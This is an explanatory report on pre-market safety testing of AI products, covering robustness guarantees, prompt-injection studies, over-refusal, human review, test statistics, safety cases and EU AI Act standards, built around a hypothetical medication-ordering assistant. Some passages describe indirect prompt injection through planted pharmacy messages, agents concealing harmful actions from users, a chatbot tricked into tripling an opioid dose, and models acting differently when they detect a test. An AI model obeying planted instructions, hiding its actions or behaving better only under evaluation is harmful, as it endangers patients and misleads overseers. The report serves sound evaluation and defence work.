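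After more than a decade of research, robust accuracy is still far below ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 entries on a public leaderboard of classifiers trained to resist such attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the best classifier got 93.6% of unaltered pictures right and 75.3% under attack, with changes of up to 8. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, average accuracy was 73% without an attack and 47% with changes of up to 4. The ImageNet classifiers were also, on average, 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary classifiers of the same design. A provider that expects many blurred photographs and few counterfeiters might reasonably choose the ordinary version.

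### A guarantee against small changes

Many early defences seemed robust until someone devised a better attack. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a guarantee that holds against any attack that makes a small enough change to the picture. Their method adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer is much more common than any other, a small change to the picture cannot alter it.

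Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let pA be the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The answer stays the same for every change smaller than the certified radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, for example, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

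Suppose the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "aspirin" and the other 10% "ibuprofen", with σ = 0.5. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The radius measures the total size of a change, on a scale where 1 is the full range of a single colour value. A change of size 0.64 could alter one value by 163 out of 255, or 100 values by about 16 each.

The proof covers the worst case among classifiers that output "aspirin" for 90% of noisy copies. With only two possible answers, a change of size d can reduce that share to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. When d is 0.64, this is Φ(1.28 − 1.28) = 50%, so "aspirin" keeps its majority under any smaller change. Testers estimate pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

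Cohen and colleagues could certify the correct answer for 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, but for only 12% at a radius of 3. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. Researchers have since added models that remove the noise before classification, as in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), but the radius they can certify is still limited. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) compares several methods on handwritten digits at a noise level of σ = 0.25. At a radius of 0.75, the original method certifies 69% of the digits and a newer one 96.9%, but neither certifies any at a radius of 1. With two categories, certifying a radius of 1 would require the model to give the same answer on more than 99.99% of noisy copies. Testers would need over 200,000 copies to establish this with 99.9% confidence, even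 if the model gave the same answer on every copy.

The guarantee also covers only small changes to the pixels, so it does not help if the pharmacy mislabeled the bottle or if someone deceives the assistant with words.

### Attacks through language

Ordinary conversation has no equivalent of the certified radius, because even a tiny change, such as adding "not" to a sentence, can reverse its meaning. Testers instead measure the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts that make a product do something it should not. The rate means very little unless testers report what the attackers could change, how many tries they had and what counted as success.

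Prompt injection is a particular danger for products that read text from outside. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines it as an attack in which someone supplies text that a model treats as instructions when it should treat it as data. The attack is direct if the attacker types the text into the product, and indirect if the product finds it in an email, web page or document. The home-care assistant reads messages from pharmacies, so an attacker might plant an instruction in one of them.

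In the assistant's test, attackers may add text to one pharmacy message and change nothing else. An attack succeeds if the order log contains a medicine or quantity that the user did not request. The testers check the log because the assistant might place a wrong order and then tell the user that it was correct. They find wrong orders in 12 of 2,000 attempts (0.6%), so the assistant fails.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that tested for this kind of concealment. Its 464 participants attacked agents in 41 scenarios that involved using tools, writing code or operating a computer. A participant could control part of one outside source, such as an email, and usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action without the agent revealing it in its final reply. Participants made about 272,000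 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

Even 0.5% may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. In the competition, successes continued at about the same pace, so the participants were not running out of ideas. However, they could see more of the agent's earlier conversation than a real attacker normally could.

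Lee and colleagues reported a much higher rate. They simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models in 12 medical scenarios, running each scenario three times with an attack and three times without. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with an attack (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without one. In a further test on three larger models, including GPT-5, the attacked models recommended thalidomide for a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 conversations.

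The two studies measured attack success differently, so they do not show that medical chatbots are many times easier to attack than other agents. Lee and colleagues let the attacker alter the patient's message, which a chatbot is supposed to act on, and used attacks prepared in advance. Dziemian and colleagues counted every failed attempt by hundreds of people. If a provider quotes a low attack success rate, a buyer should ask whose attempts the provider counted.

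Results also depend on what testers have the attacks try to achieve. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that models had become good at rejecting attacks that plainly abandon the user's request but might still accept ones that slightly spoil a good answer, for example by changing the time of a meeting. They gave attackers three tries per task and counted the task as a failure if any try worked. A model trained specifically to resist prompt injection failed 3.2% of tasks under the usual kind of attack and 36.7% when the attackers aimed for a nearly correct answer. The home-care assistant's testers should therefore try to make it change a dose from 5 milligrams to 50, as well as to make it talk nonsense.

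### Data, model and tools

The assistant can also leak information or be taken over by someone else. Testers check whether one user can get another user's list of medicines, whether an outsider can alter the model or its updates, and which requests the ordering tool will accept. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, for example, requires the company to keep test systems separate from live ones and to check that nobody has tampered with its software.

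The evaluation should test the ordering tool separately, without the language model. If the tool accepts an order for 500 sleeping pills from anyone who sends a properly formatted request, the assistant is safe only as long as its model never makes that request. A tool that rejects anything outside the user's current prescriptions limits the damage even if an attack succeeds.

### Refusing too much

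The evaluation would test for over-refusal, which means turning down reasonable requests. An assistant that refused every request would never place a wrong order, but it would be useless. A grandmother who asks how many of her heart tablets would be dangerous to a toddler may have just found the bottle open, and a refusal could delay urgent help. Tests that only measure resistance to attacks can reward over-refusal. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a defence can lower the attack success rate simply by refusing broadly.

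*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 openly available models refused harmless prompts and complied with harmful ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated. On one set of prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests and complied with 0.3% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% and complied with 29.7%. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both, at 0.8% and 0.2%, so a provider can avoid one failure without accepting a high rate of the other. Airavata-7B did badly on both, refusing 40.7% of harmless requests and complying with 11.7% of harmful ones.

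Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Testers might check whether the home-care assistant refuses more often when a user mentions depression or a disability. They should also try each request in several wordings. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that most tests of over-refusal judge each prompt separately, so they can miss a model that answers a question and then refuses it when the wording changes slightly.

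### Can a person catch the mistake?

Providers often answer worries about errors by saying that a person will check the product's work. Testers can measure how well this works by planting errors. They put 40 wrong orders among 400 that the assistant has flagged and ask a pharmacist to review them at normal working speed. The pharmacist catches 34, or 85%, which is below the required 90%. If 2% of flagged orders were wrong in real use, about 3 in 1,000 flagged orders would be wrong and get past the pharmacist. The real figure could be higher, because people may pay less attention when errors are rarer than in the test. The pharmacist also never sees wrong orders that the assistant fails to flag.

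In Utah, a physician has to review Doctronic's prescription renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy, and the company must measure how often physicians agree with the software. High agreement could mean that the software is good or that busy physicians approve whatever they see. To tell which, some physicians would have to decide before seeing the software's recommendation, or the testers would have to plant errors.

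Users are an even weaker check. Dziemian and colleagues note that even a full record of an agent's actions is too long and complicated for most people to inspect, so users tend to rely on the final reply. A product has to be more reliable when people check it less. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone.

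### Why the model's results are not enough

As with the talking toys, the developer's tests of its model are weak evidence about the finished product. They did not cover the assistant's label reader, pharmacy messages or ordering tool.

Behaviour that makes a model safe in general can be harmful in a particular product. Suhas and colleagues tested four models on 250 scenarios from a trauma treatment in which patients deliberately revisit a frightening memory. The models tended to comfort the patients and steer them away from the memory, which would be kind in most conversations but defeats the purpose of the treatment. In the most severe cases, three of the four models scored between 0.22 and 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness, while all four scored above 0.9 for acknowledging the patient's feelings. These scores came from a panel of three language models, so the scores are weaker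 evidence than clinicians' ratings would be.

A bad result may not carry over to the product either. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that a security firm said it had made Doctronic's public chatbot triple a dose of the opioid OxyContin. Doctronic replied that its Utah programme checks every prescription against strict rules and excludes OxyContin regardless of the chatbot's output. If those rules work as described, the same attack could not produce an OxyContin prescription in Utah. It might still affect advice or the renewal of another drug, but finding out would require testing the Utah product.

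### Fixing, retesting and recording

The home-care assistant has failed several requirements, so its provider makes changes. It adds Spanish medical texts to the model's reference material, asks users to retake dim photographs, and has the assistant pass questions it is unsure about to a pharmacist. To protect against planted instructions, it makes the ordering tool reject anything outside the user's current prescriptions and adds a filter that blocks suspicious messages.

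The testers then repeat every test, including the ones the assistant passed, because a correction can cause a new failure. They also write new attacks, since the provider may have blocked only the ones it knew about. This time, none of 2,000 attempts produces a wrong order, but the assistant refuses 9% of reasonable requests, up from 2%. The new filter blocks ordinary pharmacy messages that contain words such as "urgent" and "immediately". The provider narrows the filter, and the testers start a third round.

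When the assistant meets every requirement, the provider records the exact versions of the model, instructions, filters and tools, along with the test questions, the results and the failures it corrected. If the product has serious hazards, the provider may present this evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case should also list the remaining risks and the later changes, such as a new language model, that would require new tests.

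## How much testing is enough for a pass?

After its repairs, the home-care assistant placed no wrong orders in 2,000 attempts by attackers. But a product that places a wrong order once in every 5,000 attempts, on average, would still have about a two-in-three chance of placing none in 2,000. Before anyone can call the result a pass, they have to decide how rare wrong orders must be, and then run enough trials to support that figure.

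### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a product fails on any one trial, and suppose the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

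p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the assistant's 2,000 clean attempts support a claim of fewer than 1 wrong order in about 670 attempts. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean attempts, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000. If customers ask the assistant 100,000 questions a day, a dangerous answer to 1 question in 1,000 means 100 dangerous answers a day, so the larger test may be worth running.

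The 5% is the chance that a product exactly at the limit passes by luck. A product that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test. The 5% also assumes that the provider runs the test only once. If a provider draws ten fresh sets of 3,000 questions and reports only the best result, a product that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 40% chance of at least one set with no failures. An authority that relies on the provider's tests therefore needs to see all of them.

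Luck also affects tests that allow some errors. The assistant has to answer at least 98% of questions correctly overall, and at least 95% in every user group. A regulator can apply a pass mark to the score itself, as China does for public chatbots, or require confidence that the true rate is above the mark, which is harder to achieve. To show with 95% confidence that its true accuracy is at least 98%, the assistant could get no more than 12 of 1,000 questions wrong. To show with the same confidence that its accuracy in Spanish is at least 95%, it could get no more than one of 100 Spanish questions wrong. Testers therefore need to include more questions for small user groups than their share of customers would suggest.

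### Similar questions and repeated attacks

Testers often produce 3,000 questions by writing 300 templates and varying each one ten times, for example by changing the name of the medicine. If the assistant handles one variant correctly, it will probably handle the others too, so the later variants add less information. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 3,000 questions then carry about as much information as 545 independent ones, so if the assistant makes no errors, testers can conclude only that its error rate is below about 1 in 180.

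Real correlations may be lower. In the families of four similar puzzles that Kelly and colleagues used, the correlation for the 12 best models was between 0.09 and 0.20. At those values, the 300 templates would be equivalent to between about 1,070 and 1,660 independent questions. Testers can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, so they have to use an estimate from earlier rounds or assume a cautious value.

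Asking the same question again is also useful because a model may answer it differently the second time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to examine when it refuses. A single run differed from the majority result of the 20 on about 7.5% of prompts.

Kelly and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when models had to be right every time, and two causes contributed about equally across the models. Each model got some questions wrong on all six runs, and one run is enough to find these. It got others right only some of the time, so a single run could easily miss the problem. Requiring every answer to be right also widened small differences in accuracy between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 when all 16 answers in a family had to be right. The stricter figure is more relevant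 to someone who asks about the same tablets every morning.

Attackers also get more than one try. To keep the chance of success below 1% for an attacker with 100 independent tries, the provider would need a success rate below about 1 in 10,000 per try. Showing that takes about 30,000 clean attempts. After the assistant's 2,000 clean attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, which would give an attacker with 100 tries a 14% chance of causing a wrong order. Locking an account after five suspicious messages may be cheaper than running another 28,000 attacks, but it only helps if attackers can't open new accounts. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later tries may be better than their first.

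### When good products fail the test

A test that allows no failures often rejects good products. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 trials, and a product fails on average only once in 2,000. Although its failure rate is half the limit, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure.

Testers can allow a few failures and run more trials to compensate. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, give the general formula. If testers allow k failures in n trials, the chance that a product with failure rate p passes is

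Σ (from i = 0 to k) [n! / (i!(n − i)!)] pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Testers choose n so that a product exactly at the limit passes only 5% of the time. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this gives:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% | over 99% |

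A product exactly at the limit is equally likely to pass any of the four tests. The longer tests are more likely to pass a product that is safer than the limit, but they cost more, so a small firm may prefer to make its product much safer than the limit and take the shortest test. Allowing failures suits some hazards better than others. An authority might accept five misread labels in 10,500 trials, but if the assistant recommends a lethal dose even once, testers should find out why before counting it as one of the five allowed failures. If the provider then changes the product, the count has to start again.

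A sequential test can avoid some of these trials. The statistician Abraham Wald devised the standard method during the Second World War. After every trial, testers compare how well two failure rates fit the results so far, and stop when one fits much better than the other. Suppose an authority wants a product with a failure rate at the limit to pass at most 5% of the time, and one with half that rate to pass at least 80% of the time. Under Wald's rule, a product passes after about 5,540 trials without a failure, and each failure adds nearly 1,400 trials to that requirement. A product that fails three times in the first 1,000 trials fails the test. A fixed test with the same error rates would take about 19,400 trials. On average, the sequential test takes roughly a third fewer trials than that for the better product and less than half as many for the worse one.

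Testers have to choose the stopping rule in advance, because if they stop when the results look good, they will pass too many bad products. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) proposes a looser approach of repeating each prompt until the estimated failure rate settles, usually after 20 to 50 samples. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting runs, but a settled estimate is weak evidence that a failure is rare. After 50 clean samples of one prompt, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate.

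### 275 million miles

Self-driving cars are the classic case of a product that nobody can test for long enough. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. By the rule of three, the answer is 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously over six years.

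The 275-million-mile figure applies only if nobody dies. To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers. Safer cars would need even more miles because deaths would be rarer. If the cars were actually 20% safer than human drivers, testers would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer. If the cars were only 5% safer, testers would need 215 billion miles.

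Less serious events are easier to count. Showing that a car causes no more reported injuries than human drivers would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, or about two months for the fleet. But injuries are an imperfect guide to deaths, because a car with few minor crashes may still have an unusual fault that kills someone.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, such as simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot schemes. Developers have since used all of these, and they compare their cars' crashes and injuries with those of human drivers. Regulators have let the cars onto the road in stages. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public use. Some of the evidence in a staged release therefore comes from customers and passers-by. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How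 Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) sets out the argument for accepting this, which is that cars allowed out early may improve faster and save more lives in the end. But a bad crash could turn the public against them.

An AI model can answer 275 million questions much sooner than a car can drive 275 million miles, but someone still has to write the questions and judge the answers. Testing it on 275 million similar questions would also provide far less evidence than testing it on the same number of varied ones.

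### Better attacks instead of more prompts

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence when the harm is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the effect for a reviewer who considers two rates of harmful answers equally likely, 1 in 1,000 prompts and 1 in 2,000. The model then passes every prompt in AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. This result has a 59% chance at the higher rate and a 77% chance at the lower one, so the reviewer should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. If the two rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would lower it to below 7%.

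A single failure can also raise or lower the probability of the worse rate, depending on the case. In the first case, one harmful answer in 520 would raise that probability to about 61%. In the second case, the same result would be mildly reassuring, because a model with the worse rate would be expected to produce about five harmful answers.

Kaur also argues, more practically, that skilled attackers can replace many ordinary prompts. Suppose a red team, a group that attacks a product to find its faults, can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a model, a reviewer who initially thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should put the chance that it is unsafe at 10%. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, testers would need roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts to learn as much. A team that also breaks 90% of safe models would provide no evidence either way,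 however high its attack success rate. These percentages are illustrative. A real team would have to establish its own by attacking models already known to be safe or unsafe, and few such models exist for the rarest harms.

### Why results may not carry over to use

The calculations so far assume that test questions resemble the ones customers will ask. Suppose the home-care assistant gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 10,000 ordinary questions but to 1 in 50 questions from people who take ten or more medicines. If those people ask 5% of the questions in real use and none in the test, the real failure rate is about 1 in 900, or 11 times what the test measured. Adding more ordinary questions would not correct this error, but it would make testers more confident in their estimate.

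One remedy is to take the test questions from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, describes a method that uses recent conversations between users and an existing model, with identifying details removed, to see how a new model would behave. This should produce a more realistic mix of questions than testers could invent. But a first product has no earlier conversations to use, and even a million conversations may not include an example of a very rare danger.

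Test data can also be contaminated, meaning that the questions or answers were in the model's training data. The model may then repeat an answer that it could not have worked out. If a medical question bank has been on the internet for years, a high score on it is weak evidence of how the model will perform on new patients. Kelly and colleagues kept 432 of their 544 puzzles private and released the rest. Keeping questions private makes it harder for outsiders to check them for mistakes, and the protection weakens if a provider can take the test repeatedly and learn from the results.

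Some models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which can make them look safer or less safe than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

Test results also depend on the product's settings. Many models can be set to use more or less computation for reasoning before they answer. When Kelly and colleagues switched GPT-6.2 Astra and two other models from their highest setting to a low one, the share of puzzle families that each model consistently solved fell by 18 to 20 percentage points. If a provider lowered the setting to save money after passing a test, it would be selling the product at a setting that had not been tested.

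### Safety cases

No single test settles whether a product is safe, so a provider can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. The provider starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The evidence can come from tests, simulations, the product's design, expert judgement and experience with earlier versions. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving products first published in 2020, takes this approach.

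Combining evidence about a product's parts can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the home-care assistant's provider claims that fewer than 1 request in 10,000 leads to a wrong order at the pharmacy. Showing this by testing the whole product would take about 30,000 clean trials. The provider could instead show that the language model asks for a wrong order less than once in 1,000 requests, which takes 3,000 clean trials, and that the ordering tool blocks at least 90% of wrong orders. The second claim takes only 29 trials with planted wrong orders, if the tool blocks them all, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Multiplying the model's 1 in 1,000 by the 1 in 10 that could get past the tool gives 1 in 10,000. This takes about 3,030 trials instead of 30,000, although the provider can be only about 90% confident that both claims are true.

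The multiplication is also the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that the tool blocks real wrong orders as often as planted ones. If the list of current prescriptions is out of date, both the model and the tool may make the same mistake. If the tool then blocks only half of the real wrong orders, the true rate of wrong orders getting through could be as high as 1 in 2,000. The 29 planted orders would not reveal this, because the testers made them up, and real ones are too rare to collect.

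Other kinds of evidence are harder to quantify. Kaur calculated how far a clean test should change a reviewer's mind, but left that question open for the other evidence a safety case might cite. A reviewer who has a clean test, a simulation and a pharmacist's favourable opinion has no formula for combining them, so two competent reviewers can read the same case and disagree.

The people who write a safety case usually want the product to pass, and they may look for evidence that it is safe rather than for ways it could fail. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so many years.

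## Which standards define safe and secure enough?

The home-care assistant's provider chose its own pass marks. A less careful provider could have required only 70% of answers to be correct. For a pre-market evaluation to keep bad products off the market, someone other than the provider has to set the minimum. Legislators and standards committees do this in four main ways: they fix a number, compare the product with something else, require the state of the art, or require the provider to follow a process.

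### Four ways to set a minimum

The assistant's first version answered 96% of questions correctly overall but only 78% of those in Spanish. Because this defect was obvious, the version shows what each method fails to catch.

If the law set a numerical threshold of 95% accuracy, the assistant would pass on its overall score. Officials can easily check whether a product meets a threshold, and providers know in advance what they have to achieve, but a threshold covers only the errors it was designed to count. Thresholds work best for narrow products with a known right answer, such as HIV tests, for which the EU sets them. China also applies them to public chatbots, which are much broader products.

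A comparative standard requires a product to perform at least as well as a person or an existing product. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If the assistant has to match a pharmacy's telephone helpline that answers 95% of questions correctly but takes calls only in English, it passes again. Its provider could even argue that 78% accuracy in Spanish is an improvement, because Spanish speakers had no helpline before. Comparison with an earlier product, which is common in American reviews of medical devices, can also let quality decline. If each new assistant may be one percentage point less accurate than the one before, accuracy can fall from 98% to 93% in five generations without any of them failing.

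"State of the art" usually means established good practice, which may fall short of the best laboratory results. If rival assistants get about 80% of Spanish questions right, the provider can argue that 78% is close to what the field can do. The provider could also use this argument to excuse the 12 wrong orders that attackers obtained in 2,000 attempts, because attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against even the best model in the public competition on planted instructions. A product can therefore meet the state of the art and still be too dangerous to sell. The advantage is that the minimum rises without anyone having to amend the law. Once several rivals reach 95% in Spanish, 78% is no longer good enough.

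Under a required process, the provider has to list the hazards, decide what level of risk is acceptable, test the product and keep records. This can uncover hazards that no legislator foresaw. But if the provider writes down that 75% in Spanish is acceptable, gives a reason and tests carefully, it has followed the process and the assistant passes.

The methods can cover each other's gaps. A rule requiring 95% in every language the provider advertises would have blocked the assistant's release. The rule set no threshold for planted instructions, but a required process might have found them.

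### Article 15 of the AI Act

For high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act relies mainly on required processes and the state of the art. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which the system must maintain throughout its life.

On accuracy, the provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how it measured this. The Article sets no minimum, so a provider that truthfully declares 78% has met this duty. On robustness, the system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Providers can use backups and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which the system's biased output becomes its new training data.

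On cybersecurity, the system must resist outsiders who try to change its use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must guard against poisoned training data, poisoned components from other developers, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks that extract confidential information, and flaws in the model.

Article 15 contains no error rate, attack success rate or required number of trials. Article 9, on risk management, requires numerical thresholds but lets the provider choose them. The provider must judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, and must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand. This prevents a provider from choosing its pass mark after seeing the results, as long as someone checks that it was set before testing.

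The lack of numbers in Article 15 is understandable, because the Article covers software that ranks job applicants as well as software that controls a power station, and no single accuracy figure would suit both. Legislators also seem to have known that measurement methods were missing, because they told the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. They expected harmonised standards to supply much of the detail.

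### What the European committee is writing

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission asked the two organisations for standards in 2023, before the AI Act was law, and revised the request in 2025. A draft, marked "prEN", goes to the national standards bodies for public comment and then normally to a formal vote. After the standard is published, the Commission decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal, and there is no presumption of conformity until it does.

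| Standard | Subject | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July, cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, after public comment in Germany |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft, apparently split into separate parts |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, sent out for comment in May |

EN 18286 is the first standard written for the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission made its citation public on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. The standard deals with Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, meaning a set of procedures for doing the work properly and proving it. The October 2025 draft in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) covers the whole life of a product: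 who is responsible, how the firm designs and tests it, what the firm requires of suppliers, how it controls changes and how it reports serious incidents. "Quality" in this draft means compliance with the AI Act's requirements for providers. A provider that follows EN 18286 can presume that its procedures satisfy Article 17, but it still has to show in some other way that the assistant meets Article 15.

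The risk-management standard, prEN 18228, comes closest to addressing how safe is safe enough, but it leaves providers to set the threshold. They must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the German standards body. A provider could therefore follow the standard fully with the 75% target for Spanish speakers, unless an assessor rejected its reasons. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft was ready in December 2025, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) dates its release for comment to May 2026. DIN took comments in Germany from 11 September to 11 November.

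The standard on accuracy and robustness, which matters most for the first two parts of Article 15, is also the least settled. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a notice from Serbia's standards institute, describes prEN 18229-2 as general requirements with a method for adapting them to particular uses. The committee then appears to have reorganised it. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a standards catalogue entry, now titles Part 2 "Transparency", and StandICT.eu lists accuracy as a new Part 4. The German project for Part 4 began only on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Another German notice, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still titles Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness" but gives a summary about transparency, and dates the draft January 2027. The notices do not make clear which part will cover robustness. An agreed way to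 measure either quality is unlikely soon.

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is more specific about testing. It has separate clauses on tests for poisoned data, adversarial inputs and leaks of confidential information, and on red teams that combine several kinds of attack. Testers have to consider how much the attacker knows. A clause on acceptance criteria is included, and the draft is meant to give objective grounds for deciding whether a safeguard is adequate. But providers still have considerable discretion. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, which contains the draft's opening pages, if a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. For example, the home-care assistant's provider could replace a filter that works poorly in Spanish with a limit on what the ordering tool accepts, which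 is probably better protection.

### Why a certificate for the firm says little about the product

Many firms already advertise a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It describes an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews an organisation uses to control its work on AI. An annex lists 38 controls, and a firm must explain any it leaves out.

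If the home-care assistant's provider applies for a certificate, an auditor reads its policies, interviews staff and samples its records to check that staff follow the procedures. The auditor does not test the assistant by asking it 1,000 questions about medicines. A firm could therefore have an excellent procedure for testing each language and still have a product that fails in Spanish because the correction has not yet been made. The firm also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so a buyer who sees the logo on a box needs to know whether it covers the team that built the product. Even if it does, the buyer learns only how that team works.

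Good procedures make some failures less likely, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is weak evidence about the product. But it does not satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act. The European Commission examined the standard and found it unsuitable because its definition of risk and its overall objective differ from the Act's. The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which suits a firm thinking about its own objectives, although it also requires the firm to assess how its systems affect people. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under that definition, a dangerous answer to a patient is a large risk even if the patient will never complain and the firm's business is unlikely to suffer.

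EN 18286 corrects the objective, but it is also a standard for an organisation. Under the European Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a firm's competence or resources. The draft of EN 18286 has one clause on competence and another on resources. The committee could hardly have avoided this, because Article 17 itself requires firms to organise their work in certain ways. But it means that the only standard yet cited for the Act is the one that least addresses whether a given product works.

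### Standards for robustness and security from other bodies

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI. It addresses the problem that good results on some inputs may not be representative of results on others, as the British standards body BSI explains. Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input within a defined range. A proof might show that changing the brightness by up to 10% never makes the pill classifier name a different pill. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* lists a European version of Part 2 as still in development. A draft of Part 3 from ISO (2025) covers statistical methods, which estimate robustness from a sample.

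These standards help a tester choose a method and apply it properly. They do not specify whether a pill classifier must withstand a 10% or a 40% change in brightness, because that depends on the lighting in customers' kitchens. Formal proofs also become harder as networks grow, and they require a property that can be stated mathematically, such as "names the same pill" rather than "gives sensible advice".

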